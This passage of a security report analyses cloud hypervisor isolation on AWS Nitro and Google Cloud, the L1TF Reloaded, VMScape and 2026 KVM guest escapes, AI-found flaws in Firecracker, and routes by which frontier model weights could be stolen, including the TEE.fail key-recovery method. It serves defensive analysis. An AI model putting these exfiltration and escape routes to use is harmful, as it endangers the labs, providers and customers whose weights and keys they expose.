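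AWS had this barrier before the researchers developed their attack. It is more impressive than a patch because it worked against a combination of flaws that AWS had not specifically blocked. Both companies used specific defences against L1TF, and none of them stopped the attack.

The experiment also gives outsiders a rare look inside the Nitro Hypervisor. AWS may have removed the shell and the networking stack, but the hypervisor still contained parts of Linux, including the vulnerable code from public KVM. Its data structures were also similar enough to the public ones for the researchers to work out their layout.

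### The claim of "natural immunity"

AWS says in its Nitro whitepaper that this separation of address spaces gives the system "natural immunity" to L1TF. The experiment supports that claim for guests' memory, but the claim is too strong for L1TF in general, because the researchers used the flaw to read hypervisor memory on a production Nitro server. AWS did not rely on the design alone either. Its *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) announced "additional protections" on all EC2 hosts, though some of those hosts still ran Xen.

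Hypervisor data can be useful to an attacker even if it contains no customer secrets. Operating systems place code and data at random addresses so that an intruder does not know what to overwrite. Someone who can read the hypervisor's memory can find those addresses. A state that already had a zero-day in the hypervisor could use them to make its attack more reliable.

The researchers also left open whether AWS had removed all guest data from the hypervisor's address space. At first they could not read the hypervisor's records about A, because AWS had removed them from the main map of memory, but they later found the same records mapped in a second region and read them there. Those records did not contain A's own data, but some guest memory might also be mapped in a second place.

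Hertogh and colleagues checked two likely places and found neither A's memory in the main map nor guests' registers where standard KVM keeps them. They did not check the hypervisor's temporary working memory or its input and output buffers. The buffers may matter less on Nitro, since AWS says the cards process customers' network and storage data without putting it in host memory. AWS did not tell the researchers exactly what it removes. The researchers urged AWS to publish these details because customers' security depends on them.

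### How the two companies responded

AWS emphasized that the guest data of customers on Nitro was not at risk and that they did not need to take any action (Saidi, *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*). According to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), AWS credited Nitro's architecture for this rather than reactive patches. The experiment largely supports this account, apart from the question of leftover mappings. But AWS also installed the researchers' patch for the vulnerable code, so it evidently did not consider the leak of hypervisor data harmless.

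Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers. It paid the researchers $151,515, the top reward in its cloud programme and the first at that level, according to Paganini (2025) in *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*. It installed the same patch and then added address space isolation on its L1TF-vulnerable processors. With this isolation, KVM normally runs without access to sensitive data. It switches to a fuller memory map only when it has to, and the host can apply slower protections at those moments.

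Google's engineers had proposed this defence years earlier. *Address Space Isolation*, by Weisse, Shahid and colleagues, presented it to Linux developers with L1TF as a motivating example, and Shahid published a version for KVM in 2022. Google seems to have decided that the remaining risk did not yet justify deploying it on these servers.

Address space isolation still leaves the hypervisor's own data readable, and it works only if developers correctly identify what is sensitive. A more complete remedy would run the hypervisor on separate cores from the guests, which would protect both the hypervisor's data and the guests' data against leaks within a core. Its designers have not reported how it performs with more than one guest.

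Hertogh and colleagues praised both companies for allowing the research and argued that providers with closed policies put their customers at greater risk. The researchers notified other cloud providers but did not test them. They expect other hypervisors to contain similar code, so Azure's exposure on older Intel servers is still unknown.

### Keys in minutes, weights in millennia

The speed of the leak determines what an attacker could steal. The web server's key has 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. Once an attacker has located it, reading it at one byte a second takes a little over four minutes. The researchers needed longer on Google Cloud because half the bytes they read were wrong and they had to repeat readings.

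RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes. For a single terabyte:

10¹² bytes ÷ 1 byte per second = 10¹² seconds ≈ 31,700 years

Even if B rented 47 of the AWS host's 48 cores, each of those cores leaked data at full speed, and the weights stayed in place, stealing the weights would still take nearly 700 years.

The realistic danger is therefore that an attacker steals keys and passwords. A key that decrypts a stored copy of the weights may be only 32 bytes long. An attacker who has it and can also get the encrypted file can copy the weights over a network at normal speed. AWS keeps its own storage keys on the Nitro Cards, where this attack cannot reach them, but any password or key that A's software uses has to be in A's memory.

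### VMScape and a flaw in AMD processors

Newer processors have had related flaws. Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich found one, described in *VMScape* (2026), and disclosed it to manufacturers in June 2025. A processor records the paths programs have taken and uses that record to guess their next steps. The flaw let a guest influence the guesses the processor made for QEMU, the device emulator, which runs on the host.

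According to SecurityWeek, the VMScape attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. At that rate, reading a terabyte would take about 1,000 years, but the attack located and extracted a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes.

VMScape affects much more hardware than L1TF does. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer. To protect programs from each other, Linux already cleared the processor's record when switching between them. But control can pass from a guest to its device program without such a switch, so Linux now clears the record during this handover too. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) confirms that existing protections are sufficient when Linux applies them at that point.

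The demonstration reached the host program that serves the attacker's own guest, but not another tenant. It doesn't transfer directly to Google Cloud or AWS, because Google replaced QEMU with its own device program and AWS moved network and storage work to the Nitro Cards. Google's program has the same role as QEMU and may have needed the same fix. On Nitro, the disk-encryption key would have been on a card.

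A different experiment did find a leak between guests. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), Oleksenko and colleagues describe 304 automated test campaigns that took 88 machine-days. On AMD processors, they found that one guest can infer any bit of another's memory if the victim has used that data and it is still in the cache. The leak doesn't go through the hypervisor, so removing guest memory from the hypervisor's address space would not block it. Reserving cores probably would, because Hertogh and colleagues group this flaw with others that leak data only within a core. A provider therefore needs both defenses. AWS has both for its fixed-performance guests, but not for its burstable ones, which take turns on cores.

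### From old Intel servers to Graviton5

L1TF affects Intel processors only up to the Coffee Lake generation, because Intel fixed the flaw in later hardware. To estimate how many cloud servers might still have affected processors, Hertogh and colleagues counted the server types on offer that use them. They found four among AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose types and four among the 20 Intel-based types on Google's Compute Engine. Neither company publishes how many servers of each type it has. A customer with valuable secrets can choose a newer type or, better, a dedicated host.

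The same attack cannot work on Graviton5, because L1TF is an Intel flaw and the attack also needs two hardware threads on one core, while Graviton cores have only one. Graviton5 may still have other flaws. The C5 result also doesn't establish how well Graviton5 keeps secrets out of reach, because on Graviton5 the Isolation Engine, not the hypervisor, handles guests' registers and clears their memory. The equivalent question for Graviton5 is how much of one guest's data the Isolation Engine can address while handling another guest's request.

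Arm processors have isolation flaws too. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe one from June 2026 that affects some Arm cores. Under certain conditions, less privileged code can bypass the processor's address translation and write to, but not read, memory that belongs to more privileged code. The bulletin does not specify whether Graviton5 has the affected cores. On a processor with such a flaw, an attacker could bypass the stage-two tables even if the Isolation Engine had filled them in correctly.

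As of December 2026, no outside team appears to have published a comparable attack experiment on Graviton5. The first Graviton5 servers became generally available only in June, and the first public demonstration that L1TF could expose another guest's key on a commercial cloud came more than seven years after the flaw was discovered.

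## The vulnerability record of commercial hypervisors in use

The attacks on Google Cloud and AWS read memory through the processor at about one byte a second, but a flaw in the hypervisor's own code can give guest B's owner control of the whole server at once. Cloud providers have reduced their hypervisors partly because they expect less code to contain fewer such flaws. The public record supports this for emulated devices, which were long the usual route for escaping a guest. In 2026, however, most of the serious published flaws in KVM were in the core that stays on the main processor.

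### What the counts measure

Most counts start from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly reported flaws. In a student thesis at the University of Twente, Culda collected 1,536 entries from 2009 to 2024 for VMware, Xen, Hyper-V and KVM, and sorted them into six categories by what the affected code does. *Characterizing hypervisor vulnerabilities in cloud computing servers* (2013) compared the code of Xen and KVM with the vulnerability reports about each.

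These totals are a poor guide to isolation because one entry may describe a guest that can crash itself, another a flaw in an administrator's web page, and a third a complete escape to the host. The 2013 study left out VMware and Hyper-V because outsiders knew too little about how they worked. It found only three entries for Hyper-V, which doesn't show that Hyper-V had only three flaws, and VMware's entries were mostly about attacks on remote management software. KVM's total is also inflated compared with that of a vendor that reports only serious flaws, because since 2024 Linux's developers have issued their own entries and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security.

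Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, attribute hypervisors' flaws to their size, which they give as "several thousand lines of code". SeKVM's verified core is roughly that size. By their reasoning, even a very small hypervisor should contain some flaws unless someone has proved that it has none.

It is more useful to look at the cases in which a guest got out, and at which component let it.

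### Emulated devices were the usual way out

Insinuator's *Analysis of Hypervisor Breakouts* (2013) lists the escapes known by the end of 2012. The 2011 attack on KVM used a flaw in emulated hardware. Of the three attacks from 2012, one combined VMware flaws in an emulated disk controller, a floppy drive and a channel between guest and host, and another exploited the way VMware's ESXi handled virtual disks. Only the third, on Xen, exploited a flaw in the interface to the hypervisor itself.

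KVM's record was even more lopsided. Every public account of a KVM escape that Wilhelm knew of before 2021 had needed a flaw in QEMU or a similar program. That year, he published an escape that needed only a flaw in KVM's AMD-specific code. The flaw had been exploitable for only about five months, so he expected it to affect few real servers.

Attackers have good reason to start with devices. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes how the winning team at a hacking contest chose among emulated devices, the host's side of virtual devices, and the code that lets a guest run its own hypervisor. The team picked emulated devices because they process the most attacker-controlled input for the amount of code, and it escaped from a major hypervisor.

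Criminals and spies have also used such flaws. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, repaired three ESXi flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Two were in features that let a guest communicate or share files with the host. They exposed the restricted host process that serves the guest, and the third flaw let an attacker break out of that process into ESXi's kernel. An attacker with administrator rights in one guest could combine the three to take control of the server. Providers can leave out most such features, but the third flaw shows that attackers can escape a restricted process, which designs such as Firecracker also rely on to contain them.

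The Nitro Cards move much of this attack surface off the main processor, but their private firmware doesn't get the scrutiny that thousands of outsiders give QEMU.

### Flaws in the core that remains

The Xen flaw that disrupted AWS in 2014 was in Xen's core, so removing Dom0 would not have prevented it. When Xen emulated part of the processor's interrupt hardware, it let a guest read past the end of a small area of memory. The guest could crash the server or read data belonging to the hypervisor or other guests. AWS restarted about a tenth of EC2 in late September, before the Xen Project published its advisory on 1 October. AWS can now replace the hypervisor on a running server, so a similar flaw today would cause far less disruption, but it would be just as dangerous until AWS learned of it.

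In 2026 researchers published a series of escapes through KVM's core. Most depend on nested virtualization, which lets a customer run a hypervisor inside a guest. KVM has to combine the inner guests' translation tables with the host's into another set, called shadow tables. It must keep these correct while the customer's hypervisor changes its own tables, possibly maliciously.

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found three of the flaws. Nobell's *Januscape* describes the earliest, ITScape, as the first guest-to-host escape for KVM on Arm processors. ITScape used a timing error in the code that imitates an interrupt controller. The second, Januscape, had been in the shadow-table code for 16 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*. It was a use-after-free, in which the kernel kept using memory it had already released. A customer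 who rented a single guest could crash the server or take control of it and every other guest on it.

Kim's *Zapscape* describes the third flaw, another use-after-free in the shadow-table code, which had been present since July 2020. His public demonstration escapes from a guest on an emulated AMD machine, not in a real cloud. Kim points out that both shadow-table flaws are in KVM itself, so a provider that has replaced QEMU with its own software may still be exposed.

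Three more flaws followed. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reports one on Arm servers with nested virtualization. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the next, PwnEscape, let a guest read host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a commercial web hosting service.

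The November flaw shows that such errors can defeat isolation directly. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* explains that the processor could go on using a page of the translation tables after KVM had released it. If the guest gained control of that page, it could direct the processor to any memory on the host. Researchers from Terra Security tried this on a rented DigitalOcean server. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that they read 127 GB of the host's memory. KBY says only that the researchers made about 127 GB readable and looked up the host kernel's version as proof. They changed host memory only on their own machine.

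| KVM or Linux flaw, 2026 | Where it lay | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| ITScape, June | Virtual interrupt controller on Arm | Public code crashes the host; Kim reports an unreleased full escape |
| Januscape, July | Shadow tables on Intel and AMD | Full escape |
| Zapscape, July | Shadow tables, mainly on AMD | Full escape on an emulated machine |
| Arm flaw, September | KVM with nested virtualization | Guest can read and write host memory |
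| PwnEscape, October | Linux kernel | Host memory read on a live service; code run on the host only in a laboratory |
| CVE-2026-99312, November | Nested virtualization on AMD | Host memory readable on a live service; writing shown only on a private server |

Severity scores for the November flaw ranged from 5.5 to 8.8 out of 10. KBY attributes the lower score to how few machines were exposed. Many cloud providers surveyed by Terra were safe because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD servers. This suggests that the number of features matters at least as much as the number of lines of code. A provider that leaves out nested virtualization avoids most of the flaws in the table, whatever the size of the rest of its hypervisor.

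It is unclear how much of this applies to AWS. The Nitro Hypervisor still contains some public KVM code, but whether Zapscape affects it depends on which parts of KVM AWS kept and which servers offer nested virtualization. AWS does not appear to have published a bulletin on the question.

The 2026 flaws offer some support for the design of Graviton5's Isolation Engine. Several were errors in managing translation tables, and AWS has moved control of those tables into the Isolation Engine, whose core operations it has verified. An operation that left one guest in control of another guest's memory would not satisfy AWS's theorems. ITScape offers less support because it was a flaw in virtual interrupt handling on an Arm processor, and AWS had not yet verified the Isolation Engine's virtual interrupt handling when it described the proof's coverage in 2026. Rust also does not prevent every race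 condition between cores.

### What Google's rewards have produced

Google launched kvmCTF, a reward programme for KVM, in June 2024. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) presents it as a way to find and fix flaws in a hypervisor that both Android and Google Cloud depend on. According to SecurityWeek, the programme pays $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in host memory, $50,000 for the ability to read anywhere in it, and at most $20,000 for crashing the host.

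Kim demonstrated Januscape in this programme before it was patched, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that he won the top reward. Linux's developers merged the patch on 19 June and Kim disclosed the flaw on 6 July, so providers had about two and a half weeks to protect their servers first.

The result is less reassuring about KVM's past. Januscape went unreported through 16 years of public development, including Google's search of KVM by reading code and fuzzing, and then through two years in which it was worth $250,000. Anyone who had found it earlier and kept it secret could have used it against every exposed server. Kim says KVM flaws will keep appearing and advises providers to set up a patching process they can sustain.

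### Firecracker and the flaws AI systems found

Firecracker is a better test of small code because AWS wrote it in a memory-safe language and gave it few devices. It still had two notable flaws in early 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes one in the jailer, the companion program that restricts each Firecracker process in case a guest escapes. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another, could make the jailer overwrite files on the host.

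The second flaw was in the boundary with the guest. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest's administrator could make Firecracker write outside a buffer in one of its device interfaces. This could crash the process and might, under further conditions, let the guest run code on the host. The interface was off by default, and AWS says none of its own services was affected. Because the interface was optional, the flaw supports the case for leaving features out, even in a program with few.

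AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting this flaw, and Anthropic (2026) lists it among those its Claude models found. On the day of AWS's bulletin, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a very similar flaw that Anthropic's model had found in an unnamed virtual machine monitor. The monitor was in production use and written in a memory-safe language, but a malicious guest could write outside a buffer in its host process. The model could not turn the flaw into a working attack, though crashing the process would be easy. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet repaired the flaw, whereas AWS announced its repair that day, so the two may be separate.

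Carlini and colleagues also explain why using Rust, a memory-safe language, did not prevent the flaw. A virtual machine monitor has to work with raw memory addresses, and Rust allows this in specially marked sections of code where the compiler's usual checks don't apply. The flaw was in one of those sections. The Isolation Engine manages translation tables, so it presumably needs such sections too. AWS's proof covers the memory errors that the compiler cannot rule out, but only in the verified parts.

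AI systems have also found flaws in older device software. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that, after a few prompts, Claude found a way for a guest to run code on the host through QEMU's virtual graphics device.

Carlini and colleagues had the model rank a project's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, then assigned separate agents to the most promising ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. An attacker can afford to search a small code base completely, and will probably find some flaws that earlier reviewers missed. But the owner can also search it completely before releasing it, using the full design documents. Neither can finish searching a large and constantly changing program like the Linux kernel.

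Flaws are now being found faster than they are fixed. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Firecracker was the only virtual machine monitor among the findings with an entry in the public catalogue, but most of the findings are still secret, so this is weak evidence about the others. A provider that can quickly update a small hypervisor is in a much better position than one that has to wait for a large project to work through its backlog.

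A search that finds no vulnerabilities is weaker than a proof, even if a very capable model does the searching, because next year's model may find some. Finishing the proof for the Isolation Engine's unverified parts would be worth more than another search.

### What silence about Nitro is worth

Researchers have published very few flaws in the Nitro Hypervisor itself. The clearest is the leak of hypervisor data reported in L1TF Reloaded. This short record should reassure customers only to the extent that outsiders were likely to find and publish any flaws that existed.

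Suppose a component contains n serious flaws, and each has an independent chance s of becoming public. The chance that none does is:

(1 − s)ⁿ

If a product has five flaws and outsiders search well enough that each has a 50% chance of becoming public, there is only about a 3% chance that none will, so a lack of published flaws would be good evidence that the product had fewer. If each has a 5% chance, there is about a 77% chance that none will become public, and a lack of published flaws would give a customer almost no information. These numbers are invented, but Nitro's cards are surely closer to the second case, because outsiders can study the firmware only by renting a server and probing it from inside a guest. AWS also has little need to announce a flaw that its own staff find and fix.

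The same objection applies to INTEGRITY-178's lack of publicly reported vulnerabilities. A lack of reports is stronger evidence for seL4, because anyone can read its code and finding a flaw in the verified part would make a researcher well known.

Cloud providers can fairly reply that their hypervisors get public testing that a separation kernel running in a few models of aircraft never gets. Wilhelm wrote in 2021 that almost every large provider except Azure ran on KVM. Millions of people can rent a guest and attack the hypervisor beneath it, some of them for large rewards, and installing the fix for each flaw they report makes every host safer.

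This reply is persuasive about ordinary attackers but less so about states. A researcher who finds an escape can earn $250,000 and some fame by reporting it, while an intelligence service gains by keeping it secret. Use in the field exposes flaws that somebody reports or that defenders catch in an attack, but it does little to expose flaws that a patient attacker saves for a few important targets.

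Nitro also gets only part of the benefit of Google's programme, which tests the public version of KVM. The testing helps AWS where the Nitro Hypervisor still shares that code, but it doesn't cover the Nitro Cards, which now do the device work that attackers used to target first. AWS could improve the evidence about Nitro by offering a reward comparable to Google's to anyone who breaks from one guest into another.

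## Frontier weights on cloud hosts: which routes to theft are closed

A model's weights pass through storage, a key service, a guest's memory and an accelerator, each of which depends on different code and different people. An attacker therefore does not have to escape from one guest into another to steal them.

### From storage to the accelerator

Suppose guest A belongs to an AI lab that keeps its weights in S3, AWS's storage service, and runs them on a rented accelerator server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for this task. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, is an AI security firm. With AWS's parts filled in, the design works like this:

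1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, k. It then has KMS, AWS's key service, encrypt k with a master key that never leaves KMS. Both results go into storage, where a thief would find only ciphertext.
2. The lab builds the disk image from which A will start. To keep out the lab's own staff, AWS advises removing all interactive logins, making every file system read-only and including only trusted software. AWS calls such images Attestable AMIs.
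3. A starts. NitroTPM, a virtual trusted platform module that the Nitro System provides to guests, records a measurement, h, of the software that A boots.
4. A creates a fresh pair of keys and asks KMS for k. It attaches a signed attestation document containing h and the new public key, p.
5. KMS checks the signature and compares h with h*, the measurement that the lab has approved. If they match, KMS encrypts k under p and sends it to A.
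6. A recovers k, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them. From this point the weights are readable in A's memory.
7. A's driver copies the weights to the GPUs or Trainium chips, AWS's own accelerators. They stay readable in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model runs.

The last two steps are unavoidable with current methods, because an accelerator has to multiply by the actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is not yet practical at this scale. The weights may also be readable on the way from the processor to the accelerator. Some accelerators can receive encrypted data and decrypt it in their own memory, but with others the weights cross the connection unprotected.

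The rule that KMS applies in step 5 is:

send E(p, k) only if the signature on (h, p) is valid and h = h*

Here E(p, k) means k encrypted under p. An intruder who starts a different image gets nothing from KMS, but the rule fails if someone steals the signing key or gains control of h*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the lab's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3, looks up the key that protects them, and edits the policy to allow the attacker's requests. The lab must also withdraw approval from old images, because an attacker could otherwise start one with a known flaw, wait for KMS to send it the key, and exploit the flaw.

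### Enclaves and the Isolation Engine stop short of the accelerator

An enclave could carry out steps 3 to 6 with far less software than a full guest, but it couldn't carry out step 7. It can communicate only with its parent, and AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes no way to give it a GPU or a Trainium chip. Some GPU servers, including the p6-b200 type, cannot host enclaves. AWS has published a guide to running a language model on CPUs inside an enclave, but this would be far too slow for a frontier model.

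A lab that wants accelerators therefore has to treat the whole guest as the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept this approach but warn that it exposes the guest's operating system and services to attack. AWS made this approach easier in 2025 when, according to Wilson, it introduced attestation for entire EC2 guests.

The Nitro Isolation Engine does not appear to run on any accelerator host as of December 2026. AWS names M9g, C9g and R9g as the families that have it, and none of them has accelerators. AWS's main GPU servers use other processors. *Amazon EC2 G7e instances are now generally available* (AWS, 2026) lists Intel Xeon processors for that family. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced the newest GPU systems, the P7 UltraServers, on 1 December. They use NVIDIA's own Vera processors.

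AWS says that Trainium servers use Graviton host processors but doesn't give the generation, so it is unclear whether they use Graviton5. Even if they do, the guest would normally access the accelerator as a PCI device, and AWS had not verified the Isolation Engine's PCI device management when it last described what the proof covers.

### AWS's principles and the labs' practice

AWS (2024) published three principles for protecting AI data on its servers:

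- The infrastructure operator must have no ability to access customers' AI data, including model weights.
- Customers must be able to load weights into the hardware while keeping them out of reach of their own users and software.
- Devices in the accelerator infrastructure must communicate securely, with encryption on every link that someone could reach from outside.

According to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts*, AWS considered the first principle met by Nitro and the second by KMS combined with enclaves. It planned to meet the third with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and its own Trainium2 chips. The claim about the second principle was somewhat overstated in 2024 because enclaves had no accelerators, though attestation of whole guests has since addressed much of that limitation. It is unclear whether the later servers encrypt every link that the third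 principle covers.

These principles address threats from AWS's operators, the customer's own staff and someone tapping a cable, but not from an outsider who exploits the software the customer meant to run.

Labs publish little about how they protect weights on rented servers. AWS lists Anthropic and OpenAI as Trainium customers. When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its most capable models in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the environments that hold the weights. Its paper with Pattern Labs is a set of design principles, and Irregular describes the work behind it as a research collaboration, so neither establishes that Anthropic's production servers follow the design.

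A lab can also supply its model to Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from several companies. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that Bedrock runs models only in an account that Amazon owns and model providers cannot enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from the lab, but the weights become readable inside guests whose software Amazon controls, so the lab has to trust AWS with the guest as well as the host. Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine, extends the ban on operator access to that software. AWS words the promise in terms of customers' data, and NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro did not cover Bedrock.

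Other companies rely on confidential virtual machines. The AI developer Cohere runs one of its services in guests protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the GPU needs protection too, because weights and intermediate results pass through its memory. NVIDIA has published a similar design for running a lab's model on a customer's premises while the lab keeps exclusive control of the weights.

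### A full server has no neighbour

Separation kernels and the Nitro Isolation Engine both protect guests on the same server from one another, but a server that runs a frontier model often has only one guest. For example, according to AWS, a second-generation Trainium3 UltraServer consists of 36 servers with four chips each, and its 144 chips have 20.7 TB of memory in total. A lab that needs that much memory for one model is likely to rent the whole system.

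Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in the code that reads images attached to users' prompts, and uses a malformed image to gain control of the program that runs the model. That program needs access to the weights, so the attacker can now read them and send them out through A's normal network device. This is possible even though the stage-two tables are correct, the hypervisor has no flaw, and the attestation accurately showed that A booted the approved software.

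Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many places where such a flaw might be: the code that parses inputs, the programs that contact KMS or look up network addresses, the Linux kernel, Docker, and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. The accelerator driver could also contain one. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, and evaluators can thoroughly examine only a few thousand. Even a perfect proof of the Isolation Engine would not make any of this code safer.

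Isolation between guests still matters for the lab's other machines. G7e guests come with up to eight GPUs, so a lab that needs fewer for a smaller model may share a server with other customers. More importantly, the lab's build systems, key services and monitoring tools can run on ordinary shared hosts. These systems may hold the key that decrypts the stored weights, and the key is short enough that even the slow leaks researchers have demonstrated could expose it. The Isolation Engine is therefore more useful for protecting a lab's keys than its running models.

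### Six routes to the weights

The table compares four kinds of host. The Graviton5 host has no accelerator, so it would hold keys or handle traffic while the model runs elsewhere. The confidential virtual machine is an SEV-SNP or TDX guest with a GPU that supports confidential computing. The separation kernel, such as PikeOS or INTEGRITY-178B, runs on a machine the lab owns. Like the Graviton5 host, it would hold keys, because neither kernel's certificate covers an accelerator. "Narrowed" means an attacker needs something rarer or riskier than before.

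| Route | Ordinary Nitro | Graviton5 host | Confidential virtual machine | Certified separation kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant escape | Closed on a full server; narrowed on a shared one | Narrowed further by proof | Narrowed; hardware leaks remain | Closed if the lab admits no outsiders |
| Provider insider | Narrowed | Narrowed to the same degree | Narrowed further | Replaced by the lab's own insiders |
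| Flaw in the guest's software | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed by dividing the software |
| Malicious firmware update | Narrowed by AWS's controls | Same controls; proof not tied to the running code | Narrowed; partly visible in attestation | Narrowed by rare, reviewed changes |
| Physical access | Narrowed by guards and memory encryption | Narrowed by guards and memory encryption | Narrowed by guards; encryption broken in 2025 | Left to the lab's own guards |
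| Legal compulsion | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open through the lab itself |

**Co-tenant escape.** A customer who fills an ordinary Nitro server leaves no room for a hostile guest. On shared servers, AWS keeps guest memory out of the hypervisor's address space. This defense withstood the L1TF Reloaded attack, but a hypervisor flaw could still expose A. On Graviton5, an attacker who took over the hypervisor would need a second flaw, possibly in the Isolation Engine's unverified device and interrupt handling. On a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can read only encrypted memory, though guests may still leak data through shared parts of the processor. A lab that owns its machine can choose every program on it, which satisfies the INTEGRITY-178B evaluation's assumption about covert channels.

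**Provider insider.** Nitro is designed to give AWS staff no way to log in to a host, and NCC Group found no gap in the design. An insider who controls software updates, the control plane or KMS could still do serious damage. Graviton5 doesn't change this, because AWS's proof covers the hypervisor and not the people who can replace it. A confidential virtual machine goes further because the processor blocks the provider's software from reading its memory, and a signature from the chip maker attests to this. A privately owned machine with a separation kernel has no cloud staff, but the kernel's security certificates apply only if the lab's administrators are trustworthy.

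**Flaw in the guest's software.** Nitro, Graviton5 and confidential virtual machines protect a guest's memory from software outside the guest, so none of them stops an attacker who is already inside. A separation kernel can put keys, network code and the model in different compartments, so a flaw in one exposes only part of the system. An attacker in the compartment with the weights could read them but might not be able to send them anywhere.

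**Malicious firmware update.** AWS's reviews and signing controls make it hard for one person to insert malicious code into Nitro. But AWS updates the Nitro software on running GPU servers, so a malicious update could take effect after A had passed its attestation and received the key. Graviton5 hosts use the same update process, and customers can't yet check whether the Isolation Engine on a server is the one AWS verified. SEV-SNP and TDX report the version of the processor's security firmware, so a lab can refuse an unfamiliar version, but it would accept a malicious one that the chip maker had signed and listed as good. A certified kernel changes rarely and an evaluator can examine each change, but known flaws stay in place for longer.

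**Physical access.** AWS relies on guards, access controls and the memory encryption in its newer servers. Confidential virtual machines depend more on memory encryption, because they are meant to keep out the provider, which has the server in its building. Researchers defeated that encryption in 2025. Separation kernels are certified on the assumption that the machine is in a secure place.

**Legal compulsion.** A court order can override AWS's service terms. AWS has no login tool, so it has no ready way to comply today, but a government might order it to build one or to release a key from KMS. NCC Group gave no assurance about changes made under compulsion, and the Isolation Engine does not change this. If a lab uses a confidential virtual machine and keeps its master key elsewhere, the provider could hand over only encrypted memory, but a government could then turn to the chip maker. A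 lab with its own machines can receive an order directly. For a foreign state, this route depends mainly on whether the servers, or people with authority over them, are within its jurisdiction.

### The 2025 attacks on memory encryption

Three sets of results from autumn 2025 showed how cheaply someone with physical access can attack confidential computing. All used an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used one built from about $50 of parts. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then silently redirects memory addresses so that the processor reads or replaces protected data. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a different interposer to extract an attestation key from Intel's older SGX system.

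Both attacks worked on DDR4 memory, which newer servers have replaced with DDR5. TEE.fail, presented in October 2025 by several of the WireTap researchers, works on DDR5 and used equipment that cost less than $1,000. It affects Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who records the memory traffic can recognize repeated values without decrypting them.

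That is enough to recover a signing key. The processors' attestation systems use a common signature scheme called ECDSA, in which each signature needs a secret random number, n. If z is the number being signed, d the private key, (r, s) the signature and q a public constant, then:

d = (s · n − z) / r, calculated modulo q

Everything on the right except n is public. The researchers used patterns in the encrypted memory traffic to work out n, then computed d from a single signature.

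With d, an attacker can sign a document stating that any computer is running the approved image. The signature would be valid and h would equal h*, so the key service in the design above would encrypt the data key for the attacker's machine. If the service accepts any genuine processor of the right type, the attacker can use one they bought and opened at home, and doesn't need access to the lab's server. The researchers also showed that stolen processor keys could undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs by making an unprotected system look protected.

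Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. A lab can reduce the danger by accepting signatures only from specific processors that it knows are in a guarded building, but it then depends on the provider's guards and records and loses much of its independence from the provider.

The researchers did not test Nitro's attestations, which AWS's own system signs. These may not have the same weakness, but they also depend on a signing key staying secret. The risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list for any such system include theft of the hypervisor's signing key and hypervisor flaws that allow forged signatures.

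### Measured against SL4 and SL5

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for SL4 and SL5, its two security levels for defending against attackers with state resources. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize three conditions that the protected environment must meet.

A cloud host that holds frontier weights must resist physical attacks. Nitro relies on the building's security for this, and the 2025 results show that current confidential processors can't provide that protection on their own. The equipment for such an attack costs no more than RAND's budget for an amateur, so the main obstacle is getting an accomplice into the data centre, which is well within the means of an SL4 attacker with state resources.

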